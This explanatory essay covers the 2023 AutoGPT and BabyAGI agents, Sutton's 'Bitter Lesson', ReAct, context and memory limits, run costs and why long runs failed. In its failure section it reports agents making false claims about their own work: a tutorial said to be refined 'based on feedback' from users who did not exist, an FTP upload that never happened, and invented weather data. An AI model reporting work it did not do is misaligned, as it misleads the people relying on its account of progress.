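# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the bitter lesson: what the 2023 wave of autonomous agents showed

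## The bitter lesson and what a language-model agent is

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs from spring 2023 that ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop, so that it could work towards a goal without a person typing each instruction. Enthusiasts hoped for software that could carry out whole projects alone, but most runs got stuck or lost track of the goal. By 2026 similar programs were finishing long tasks unattended, and researchers disagree about how much of that change came from better models and how much from better programs around them. Several of them frame the disagreement with Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson", which predates all of these programs.

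### Sutton's argument

Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal makes the successful ones more likely. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin".

Sutton's argument starts from the exponentially falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten. Yet Sutton observes that most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were constant. On that assumption, putting human knowledge into a program is one of the only ways to improve it, so the approach is sensible. But the assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

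According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but the gains later level off and the knowledge eventually holds back further progress. He attributes this partly to the time spent encoding knowledge, which is not spent on methods that use more computation. He adds that people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and that the knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton allows that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", and claims only that in practice they tend to.

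Sutton argues that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computation. Search tries many possible continuations and keeps the best, while learning adjusts the numbers inside a program using data or experience. Both can use almost any amount of computation, since one can always search further or train longer. In his account, breakthroughs eventually come from scaling up one or both, and they are bitter because they defeat the approach that most of the field preferred. He advises building in only methods for discovering things, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

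Sutton generalizes from the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He expects the pattern to continue because the price of computation keeps falling.

### Go as the model case

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The search methods that worked for chess worked badly for Go. A chess player has 20 possible first moves, while a Go player has 361. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody had an equally simple formula for Go.

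So programmers wrote down what good players know. Around 2001 a competitive program could contain 50 to 100 modules, each for a different aspect of the game. These programs handled many local fights well but lost the game as a whole. In 1998 very strong players could still beat them after giving them an enormous head start of 25 to 30 stones. Many in the field concluded that the programs needed more and better knowledge. The most important detail for Sutton's argument is that faster computers improved these programs almost not at all.

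In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays random games from it to the end many times and counts the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. This method needs very little knowledge of Go, and a faster computer can play more of these games. By 2009 such programs had reached the level of an advanced amateur.

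DeepMind's AlphaGo then added learning. It combined tree search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Sutton wrote that the long effort to get by without search "proved irrelevant, or worse".

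Chess is a messier case than Sutton's essay suggests. Sutton credits massive, deep search for IBM's Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them, about the value of a rook whose path a pawn only half blocks, was critical in the second game of the match. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, so the long-run pattern held. Nielsen guesses, without offering evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and until then a mixture of knowledge and computation may well be the best approach.

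### Language models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Its calculations use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It writes a sentence by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

The text that goes into one such call has to fit in the context window, whose size is measured in tokens. In ordinary use the model's weights don't change between calls, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. For the model to take account of something that happened an hour ago, the program has to put it back into the text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) claims that the quality of each response depends mainly on what is in the window. When the history no longer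 fits, the program has to leave some of it out. One option is to keep past text in a vector memory, which indexes passages by lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, and to fetch the passages most similar to what the agent is working on.

Developers first train these models to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. They may use instructions with good responses, human ratings, or the outcomes of tasks, such as whether code passes its tests. Training on ratings or outcomes is usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

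### From model to agent

Both kinds of model only produce text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and act again. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can post-train other models, divides an agent into the model and the scaffold. The scaffold, which many people prefer to call the harness, is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop. In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the current text to the model, carries out any tool request in the model's output and adds the result to the text for the next turn.

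Scaffolds can contain much more. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components that appear across agent frameworks: an instruction to split the task into sub-goals, a set of tools, a working memory, a format for reasoning step by step, and a request after each step for the model to evaluate its own work. Most of these are just more text in the prompt. Sutton's essay is relevant because each component reflects somebody's idea of how a capable worker does a job.

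The simplest loop of this kind, and still the core of the coding agents that *PostTrainBench* evaluates, is ReAct, short for "reason" and "act". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from the standard description of an agent. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $A$, with probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ that depend on the context so far:

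$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, and calls an action from $L$ a "thought". A thought is added to the context that the model takes as input at the next step, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation.

For questions about facts, they gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returns the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. One question asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. In shortened form, the run goes like this:

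1. Thought: find the page on Milhouse and see where the name comes from. Action: search "Milhouse".
2. Observation: he is a recurring character in the series, created by Groening. There is nothing about the name.
3. Thought: the passage leaves this out, so try the phrase "named after". Action: lookup "named after".
4. Observation: the name comes from US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous.
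5. Thought: that settles it. Action: finish with "Richard Nixon".

The researchers wrote this run by hand. It is one of six examples they placed before every new question, and the model continued in the same format. The model was PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and nobody had trained it to act.

The thoughts made the most difference in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which a single task can take more than 50 steps. The model completed 71% of 134 unseen games when its examples included thoughts, and 45% when it had the same kind of examples without them. Both figures come from the best of six sets of examples. The average with thoughts was 57%, and even the worst set with thoughts, at 48%, beat the best set without them. ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. It got 27.4%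 right, against 29.4% when the model reasoned from what it had learned in training and looked nothing up.

Yao and colleagues then read a sample of the HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning. Often, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not stop. They suspected this happened because they always chose the most probable token. They also capped the runs at only seven steps, because more steps did not improve the results.

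Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts account for this performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and reports that even trivial changes, such as swapping in synonyms, can disrupt it. On that view, much of the 71% came from help that people had put into the prompt.

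The same 2022 experiments also varied the model. With a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, the loop's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 70.9% to 78.4%. The researchers thought this might be because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow human instructions. They also tried smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA, and with these models ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After they trained the models further on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four. A PaLM with 8 billion weights, trained this way and using ReAct, then outperformed a prompted PaLM with 62 billion weights, whichever prompting method the larger model used.

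### Three answers about where later ability came from

So from the start, developers could improve an agent by changing the model or by changing what surrounds it. Let $P(m, s)$ be the share of some set of long tasks that an agent finishes with model $m$ and scaffold $s$. Write $m_0$ and $s_0$ for a model and scaffold of 2023, and $m_1$ and $s_1$ for their counterparts of 2026. Everyone accepts that $P(m_1, s_1)$ is far above $P(m_0, s_0)$. They disagree about the mixed cases, which are the old model in the new scaffold, $P(m_0, s_1)$, and the new model in the old scaffold, $P(m_1, s_0)$.

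One answer is better scaffolds. On this view, the 2023 model was already capable enough but lacked good tools, sensible handling of the context window and a well-designed procedure. If so, $P(m_0, s_1)$ should be close to $P(m_1, s_1)$, and a 2026 model in a 2023 loop should still get stuck. Few people would now make the claim that strongly. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) makes a milder one, reporting that procedures supplied by the developer still matter with GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

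A rival answer is better-trained models, and it predicts the reverse. The new model should do nearly as well in a plain loop as in an elaborate scaffold, and the new scaffold should help the old model only a little. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, take this position for agents that do machine-learning engineering. They cite Sutton and argue that post-training for coding work substitutes for structure that people used to design by hand. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) likewise predicts that complex scaffolding will help less as base models improve. This view also predicts that the gap between an elaborate scaffold and a plain one should narrow when both are tested on a series of models from weak to strong.

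It is also possible that the two improved together and that each needed the other. A scaffold built for hours of work is little use to a model that cannot recover from an error message, and a model trained to run and debug code gains little in a scaffold that gives it nowhere to run any. Then both mixed cases should fall well short of $P(m_1, s_1)$, and the whole gain should be larger than the two separate gains added up:

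$$P(m_1,s_1) - P(m_0,s_0) > [P(m_0,s_1) - P(m_0,s_0)] + [P(m_1,s_0) - P(m_0,s_0)]$$

In a weaker form of this view, the model and the scaffold contributed about equally, and neither depended on the other.

Published scores alone cannot separate these answers. As Brilliantov and colleagues note, results for new scaffolds have risen alongside the ability of the models inside them, and different teams rarely use the same model. A fair test has to change either the model or the scaffold and keep the other fixed. Even that is less clean than the notation makes it look, because developers increasingly post-train models to use tools. A model trained inside one kind of scaffold may carry some of that scaffold's procedure in its weights, even when it is run in a 2023 loop.

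## How BabyAGI and AutoGPT worked

The two best-known scaffolds of 2023 came out within days of each other. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on March 30, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI on April 2. Neither developer trained a model. Both programs called existing models in a potentially endless loop, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that April, so whatever the programs added to GPT-4 had to come from the scaffold.

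### The launch and its promises

Both projects began with the idea of an automatic entrepreneur. In his original demo, Richards gave GPT-4 the role of an AI that runs businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". Nakajima had noticed the HustleGPT craze, in which people used ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" to produce ideas, business plans and marketing copy. He wondered whether he could automate the whole process, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). His prototype's goal was to "start and grow a mobile AI startup".

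Nakajima posted the prototype on Twitter, where a friend called it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. He told Kahn he realized only then that it would work better as an agent for tasks than as a startup founder. He was an investor and new to GitHub, and he was surprised that other developers started running his code.

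The early *Auto GPT* README, the project's introductory page on GitHub, described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Further down, it called the program an experiment that might do badly in complex, real-world business scenarios, and included a request to "please share your results!" if it did well.

Despite these qualifications, AutoGPT reached the top of GitHub's trending list within two weeks, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". A year later, 161,310 GitHub users had starred the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Users posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, preparing podcasts and debugging software, but they chose which runs to post, so the videos are weak evidence of how often the agents worked. Imitations followed quickly.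 AgentGPT put a similar loop on a web page, SuperAGI offered one as a framework for developers, and LangChain, an open-source toolkit for linking calls to language models, rebuilt both AutoGPT and BabyAGI from its own components.

Latent Space proposed a new "Bitter Lesson", which held that whenever researchers try to train a model for some task, software engineers can write something on top of an existing model that does the job sooner but less efficiently. This is compatible with Sutton's account, in which hand-built structure always helps in the short run. But the same article noted that "Sparks of AGI", an early study of GPT-4, had identified planning as a notable weakness of the model. Latent Space concluded that reliable planning would probably have to wait for better models.

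### BabyAGI

BabyAGI's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, while AutoGPT had about 7,300 by mid-April. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives the whole loop and its prompts. In outline, it is this:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = names of up to 5 finished tasks, found in
              vector memory by similarity to the objective
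    result  = MODEL(objective, context, task)            # execute
    store result in vector memory, labelled with the task's name
    new     = MODEL(objective, result, task, tasks)      # create tasks
    tasks   = MODEL(objective, tasks + new)              # reorder the list
```

Each cycle consists of three calls to the same model, each with a different prompt. The execution prompt describes the model as "an AI who performs one task", and contains the objective, the names of some earlier tasks and the current task. The task-creation prompt contains the latest result, the unfinished tasks and an instruction to create new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones. The last prompt contains instructions to clean up, reorder and renumber the task list, including "Do not remove any tasks".

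LangChain ran this loop for three cycles with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today":

1. The only task is "Make a todo list". The model returns four steps, which end with writing the report and publishing it. The other two calls then produce a list of five tasks, and writing the report is third.
2. The next task is to gather data on the day's expected temperature range. The model replies that it has gathered the data, and that the forecast is for 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Five more tasks join the list, including a comparison with the historical average. Writing the report is now eighth of nine.
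3. The next task is to check the current conditions. The model replies that it is about 65 degrees with clear skies, and that the expected range for the day is 60 to 70. LangChain had set a limit of three cycles, so the run ends here without a report.

The program had no connection to any weather service, so the model made up all of these numbers. LangChain acknowledged this, describing BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima's first version also "didn't actually execute its responses", according to Kahn, and only wrote text about carrying out tasks.

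The two temperature ranges also contradict each other, probably because of how the program retrieves earlier results. It stores the full text of each result, but when it looks something up, it passes on only the *name* of the finished task. So the prompt in the third cycle could list the temperature research as finished, but it didn't contain the 55 or the 68. A later call to write the report would likewise have received a list of finished research tasks without their findings. The lookup also uses the objective as its query in every cycle, whatever the current task is.

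The list grows quickly as well. Each cycle takes one task away and adds some number $k$ of new ones. Starting from a single task, the length after $n$ cycles is

$$L_n = 1 + n(k-1)$$

if the model drops nothing when it reorders the list. In the weather run $k$ was 5 in both of the cycles that show a new list, which gives the observed lengths of 5 and 9. At that rate the list would have had 41 tasks after ten cycles. Nakajima's own introduction to the project, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, gives a warning about exactly this: the system may overload if it creates tasks faster than it completes them. GPT-4 wrote that article, from the program's code.

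Tools solved part of the problem. In a longer example on LangChain's *BabyAGI* page, the program has a web search tool and ten cycles to write a "short weather report". The first result was already a passable report of sunny skies, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity. But no step in the loop compares a result with the objective, so the program ran for nine more cycles. It added tasks to research the past month's wind speed and to draw several graphs. For the first graph, the model returned only a sentence describing one, and the program moved on as if the graph existed.

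The task list still had a sensible idea behind it. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* (2023) reported, from informal experience, that ReAct-type agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps. A written plan that the program updates after every result might keep track of progress. LangChain offered this as an intuition and didn't test it.

### AutoGPT

AutoGPT has no separate task list. Like ReAct, it has the model choose one action at a time, but it also requires the model to write out its plan again in every reply.

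The user starts by typing a name for the agent, a role, and up to five goals. For the business demo, the name was Entrepreneur-GPT and the goals included increasing net worth and running businesses autonomously. The program inserts these into a long fixed prompt, which it sends with every call. Weng, in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023), reproduces the version in use that June. After the role and the goals come:

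- **Constraints.** The model has a short-term memory of about 4,000 words and should save important information to files. It gets "no user assistance" and may use only the commands on the list.
- **Commands.** There are 20 of them. They cover searching and browsing the web, reading and writing files, working on code and running it, starting and messaging other GPT agents, generating an image and sending a tweet. The last two are "do nothing" and "task complete", which shuts the program down.
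- **Resources.** These include internet access, long-term memory and helper agents that run on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model.
- **Performance evaluation.** The model should keep reviewing its actions and criticizing its "big-picture behavior", and should use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost.
- **Response format.** Every reply has to be a single object in JSON, a text format that other programs can read.

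A reply in the business demo could look like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need a business idea before anything else.",
    "reasoning": "A simple online business has low costs.",
    "plan": "- search for ideas\n- pick one\n- build it",
    "criticism": "I should check that the idea is legal.",
    "speak": "I am going to look for business ideas."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
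    "args": {"input": "simple profitable online businesses"}
  }
}
```

AutoGPT executes only the "command" part. The "thoughts" serve the same purpose as those in ReAct. The main difference is that AutoGPT's prompt contains no worked examples. It describes the commands and the format, and relies on the model having been post-trained to follow instructions. But Weng notes that models make formatting errors and sometimes refuse an instruction, and that much of AutoGPT's code therefore deals with parsing their output.

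The full loop looks like this:

```
prompt = fixed text with the user's name, role and goals
repeat:
    memories = 10 stored items most similar to the last 9 messages
    text     = prompt + date + memories + recent messages that fit
    reply    = MODEL(text)
    show the thoughts and the command to the user
    wait for approval, unless in continuous mode
    result   = carry out the command
    add the reply and the result to the history and to vector memory
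until the command is "task complete" or the user exits
```

An early run on the net-worth goal, with a shorter list of commands, shows what this produced in practice:

1. The model issues a web search for simple and profitable online business ideas, and gets back a list of articles.
2. It requests a summary of the top article, which covers 18 ideas, and then saves five of them to long-term memory.
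3. It issues the command "Evaluate and select ideas". No such command exists, so it gets an error message.
4. It starts a second copy of GPT-4 and gives it the job of choosing. The copy returns "Blogging with affiliate marketing", and the model saves that too.
5. It invents another command, for developing and implementing the blog, and gets another error. It then starts a further copy of GPT-4, which writes a ten-point strategy that begins with choosing a niche and buying a domain name. The model saves the strategy.

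At this point the agent had a strategy for a blog but had not started one. Only the search and the summary had brought in outside information. The choice of business and the strategy both came from further calls to GPT-4, and a person could have got much the same text by typing two questions into ChatGPT. The errors involved "evaluate and select", which is a reasonable next step for a person, but the model had to find it among the available commands or do the evaluating in its own thoughts.

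By default a person had to approve every action. In the early version the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" after each one. In a later *Auto GPT* README, "y" approves one command, "y -N" approves the next N, "n" exits, and any other input serves as feedback to the model. The prompt ruled out user assistance, so the model was supposed to make every decision without asking, but the user could still stop a bad one.

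In April 2023, users had to approve each step with a keystroke unless they turned on continuous mode, which removed the approval step. The early README advised against using this mode because the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Latent Space also described such modes as very likely to go wrong and in need of close monitoring.

### Vector memory and the 8,000-token window

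The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 English words. A 50-step run doesn't fit into that. AutoGPT's code shows how tight the space was. The file *autogpt/chat.py* assembles the text for each call, and does it in this order:

1. Set aside 1,000 tokens for the model's reply.
2. Put in the fixed prompt, the date and the ten retrieved memories. If this comes to more than 2,500 tokens, drop memories until it doesn't.
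3. Add past messages, starting with the newest, until the next one would not fit.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens and a full 2,500 at the second stage, the recent messages get

$$8{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 2{,}500 = 4{,}500 \text{ tokens.}$$

If one reply and its result take 500 tokens together, that is enough for nine steps. By step 50 the full history would be 25,000 tokens, around three times the window. With GPT-3.5, which had a window of about 4,000 tokens, the same calculation leaves 500 tokens, enough for one step. AutoGPT didn't always run on GPT-4. The early README describes a GPT-3.5 mode for people without access to the larger model, and this version of the code uses whichever model the user has configured as the "fast" one. So some of what people reported about AutoGPT in 2023 was probably based on a weaker model than GPT-4.

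LangChain gave the same reason for the design change. Its earlier agents had passed the full list of steps to the model every time, which was "no longer feasible" for runs as long as AutoGPT's. AutoGPT and BabyAGI both used vector memory instead.

The lists of numbers in a vector memory, called vectors, come from a separate embedding model. Passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. One common way to compare two vectors $q$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

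$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{|q|\,|m|}$$

where $q \cdot m$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

LangChain's version of BabyAGI uses vectors of 1,536 numbers, but three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the agent's query is "How warm is it in San Francisco?" and its vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The memory contains three passages, with vectors invented for this example. All four vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the fraction equals the sum of products.

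| Stored passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The forecast is 55 to 68 degrees." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| "The wind is from the west." | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 | 0.64 |
| "The report goes on the company website." | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

A program that fetches the two best matches would put the forecast and the wind back into the prompt and leave out the website. LangChain's code measures the straight-line distance between vectors instead of their dot product. For vectors of length 1, this gives the same ranking, because the squared distance is $2 - 2\,(q \cdot m)$, which falls as the similarity rises.

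BabyAGI used Pinecone, a vector database built for collections of millions of passages, where comparing the query with every passage is slow. Weng describes the usual shortcut of searching for approximately the nearest vectors, which loses a little accuracy but is far faster. A 50-step run doesn't need this shortcut, because it stores perhaps 50 or 100 passages, and an ordinary computer can compare the query with all of them almost instantly. In April 2023, Latent Space was already asking why everyone used Pinecone "to store like 10 things in memory".

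A more serious problem is that the passage the agent needs may not resemble the query, which in AutoGPT is the text of the last nine messages. Suppose a website refused a download on step 5, and on step 40 the model is about to try the same download again. The record of the refusal enters the prompt only if it is among the ten best matches for the messages since about step 35 and fits within the 2,500-token limit. Otherwise, the prompt contains no record of the earlier attempt, which is one way an agent could end up repeating itself.

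One of the constraints in AutoGPT's prompt advises the model that, if it wants to recall past events, "thinking about similar events will help you remember". This describes the mechanism fairly well. The thoughts the model writes become part of the recent messages, which form the next query, so writing about a subject makes the program more likely to fetch old passages about it. But the model has to suspect there is something to recall. Weng makes the related point that retrieval gives a model access to much more text, but is less powerful than having the model read everything directly in its context window.

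### What a run cost

OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token, at \$0.03 per thousand tokens of input and \$0.06 per thousand of output. Take a run of 50 steps, each with 6,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. One step costs

$$6 \times \$0.03 + 0.5 \times \$0.06 = \$0.18 + \$0.03 = \$0.21,$$

so the run costs $50 \times \$0.21 = \$10.50$.

Input accounts for \$9 of this, or 86%, because the program has to resend the instructions, the command list and the recent history at every step. A wasted step costs as much as a useful one. In step 3 of the net-worth run, for instance, the user paid for the whole prompt and got back the name of a command that didn't exist.

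The estimate is in line with what the developers reported. The early README put a full day of development at up to \$20 in API costs, about the price of two such runs, and called the program "quite expensive to run". A person watching each step could at least see the bill. In continuous mode, an agent that took one step every 30 seconds would cost about \$25 an hour, whether or not it made progress. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate danger of these programs was accidental charges from OpenAI.

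## How the agents failed and what people thought would fix them

### Repetition

By mid-April 2023, two weeks after AutoGPT came out, users were tweeting about agents that had been stuck in loops all night. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) cited several of these reports as evidence that the program often could not solve the problem it was given.

One cause of repetition is that earlier steps drop out of the prompt. Avram Piltch, who tested both programs for Tom's Hardware that April, asked BabyAGI to choose and write five how-to articles about Windows 11. The program produced a list and wrote the first article, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one. It kept doing this, sometimes with a topic from two steps before, until Piltch stopped it.

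BabyAGI's prompts probably explain this. In the version that LangChain published, neither the call that creates tasks nor the call that reorders them receives the tasks finished earlier, so the model could easily put a finished topic back at the top of the list. AutoGPT kept more history, but with GPT-4 it had room for only about nine recent steps.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. In a blog post titled *Auto GPT*, Dan Corin described his third attempt to use AutoGPT, in which he asked for help with investing. The model searched the web, found a Forbes article and tried to download it again and again, even after Corin typed in a request for mutual funds. He restarted the program with the same goals. This time the model wrote a five-point plan that began with analysing the current portfolio, and chose the command "do nothing". Corin typed "find me some tickers worth investing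 in". The model repeated the five points word for word and chose "do nothing" again.

The first plan was only one message old by then, so it was almost certainly still in the context window. A language model tends to continue a text in the same manner, so a prompt that contains a plan makes the model likely to write that plan again. Yao and colleagues had suspected something similar when ReAct repeated its own thoughts. If that is right, a longer memory of a failing run could make the repetition worse.

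Code that stops an agent after three identical commands would be easy to write, but the agent would still need something better to do. Corin had never given the program a portfolio, and AutoGPT's prompt included an instruction not to expect help from the user, so the first point of the plan was impossible.

### Derailment

In both programs the model writes its own next task, which only has to follow plausibly from what came before. After several steps, an agent can end up far from its goal. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* (2023) describes an agent that the developer Sully Omar built for market research on waterproof shoes. It drifted to shoelaces, though the article doesn't explain why.

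Corin's next run shows how this can happen in a single step. He asked AutoGPT to plan a dinner party with three appetizers, two main courses and two desserts. The program found an article about recipes, but it replaced his goal with a narrower question and searched the article for appetizers that are simple and can be prepared ahead of time. Corin hadn't asked for either of those things. The article didn't answer that exact question, so the agent got no further, although the page seemed to contain recipes he could have used.

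In BabyAGI, new tasks also crowd out old ones, as they did in LangChain's weather run, and many of the new tasks may be impossible. BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger, and when Piltch ran it, the task list included working with governments and setting up food banks. The program could only write about such tasks, but nothing in the loop distinguished them from tasks it could do.

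### False reports and self-criticism

Piltch also asked AutoGPT for a tutorial on customizing the Windows 11 Start menu. After producing a first draft, the model wrote that it would need to test the tutorial on a sample group of users, and Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received", although there had been no users and the text had barely changed.

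In another run, AutoGPT spent 45 minutes building a three-page website for a company that Piltch had invented. It produced the three files, then wrote about "our successes with FTP(S) transfer", meaning an upload to a web server. Piltch had given it no server login, and as far as he knew it had no command for uploading anything.

A false report like this affects every later step whose prompt includes it. Because AutoGPT adds the whole reply to the history, a made-up claim about user feedback appears in the next prompt alongside the results of real commands, and the model continues from both. One of AutoGPT's maintainers wrote on GitHub in September 2023 that agents often fail to recognize that an action didn't work and carry on "as if all is fine".

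AutoGPT's reply format included a "criticism" field, which might have caught such mistakes. In the website run, the model wrote there that the privacy policy had to be "absolutely accurate". Piltch had told the program that the company collected no user data, but the finished policy stated that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In Corin's investment run, the field contained the same two sentences about sound financial principles on both idle turns. In a run that Xiao reproduces, it contains only the word "None".

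The model writes the criticism in the same reply as the command, before the program runs it, so the criticism can't take the command's result into account. The next reply could, but only if the result contains some sign that things went wrong. *Agents on the Brain*, an article from the same spring by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made this point about agents in general: they invent a step and get stuck because they get so little outside feedback.

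Sometimes a quick check would have caught the mistake. Corin's last request was for a simple, healthy recipe. After visiting the same website several times, AutoGPT recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup and gave a link to the recipe, but the link didn't work. AutoGPT had a command for opening web pages, and using it on the link would have revealed the problem.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. For a task of 50 steps,

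$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore fails more than nine such tasks in ten. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same two assumptions, which they compare to ones that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2023. They solve for the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

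$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 14 steps at 95% per-step reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. They conclude, optimistically, that an improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can make the feasible task ten times as long.

The argument's main flaw is the assumption that no error can be repaired. People make mistakes all the time during long projects and finish them anyway. Let $e = 1 - p$ be the error rate per step, and let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs. Only the remaining errors are fatal, so the chance of success becomes

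$$\left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n.$$

If $e$ is 5% and the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of fatal errors is $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, or 1%. The agent then does as well as one that is right 99% of the time and never repairs an error. The table shows how much repairing errors helps an agent with a 5% error rate.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
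| 0% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 88% | 61% |

These figures are a little too optimistic, because a repair takes extra steps that can also go wrong. Still, they suggest that the failures of 2023 were so damaging because the agents didn't catch or repair their own errors. An agent might fail to catch an error, as when it reported an upload that never happened, or fail to repair one, as when it downloaded the same article again.

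There is some direct evidence that agents later got better at recovering from mistakes. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 by a later model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed. The samples are small, but developers were by then training models on tasks that required this kind of recovery.

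The other assumption, that every step is equally reliable, is also wrong. Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

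To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, because the models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing mistakes that looked like their own. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem. The simple formula could therefore be too optimistic, as well as too pessimistic, for an agent like AutoGPT, which put its own earlier replies into every prompt.

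Data on real tasks don't settle which effect is larger. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's results were consistent with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of that. METR's own figure was between a quarter and a sixth.

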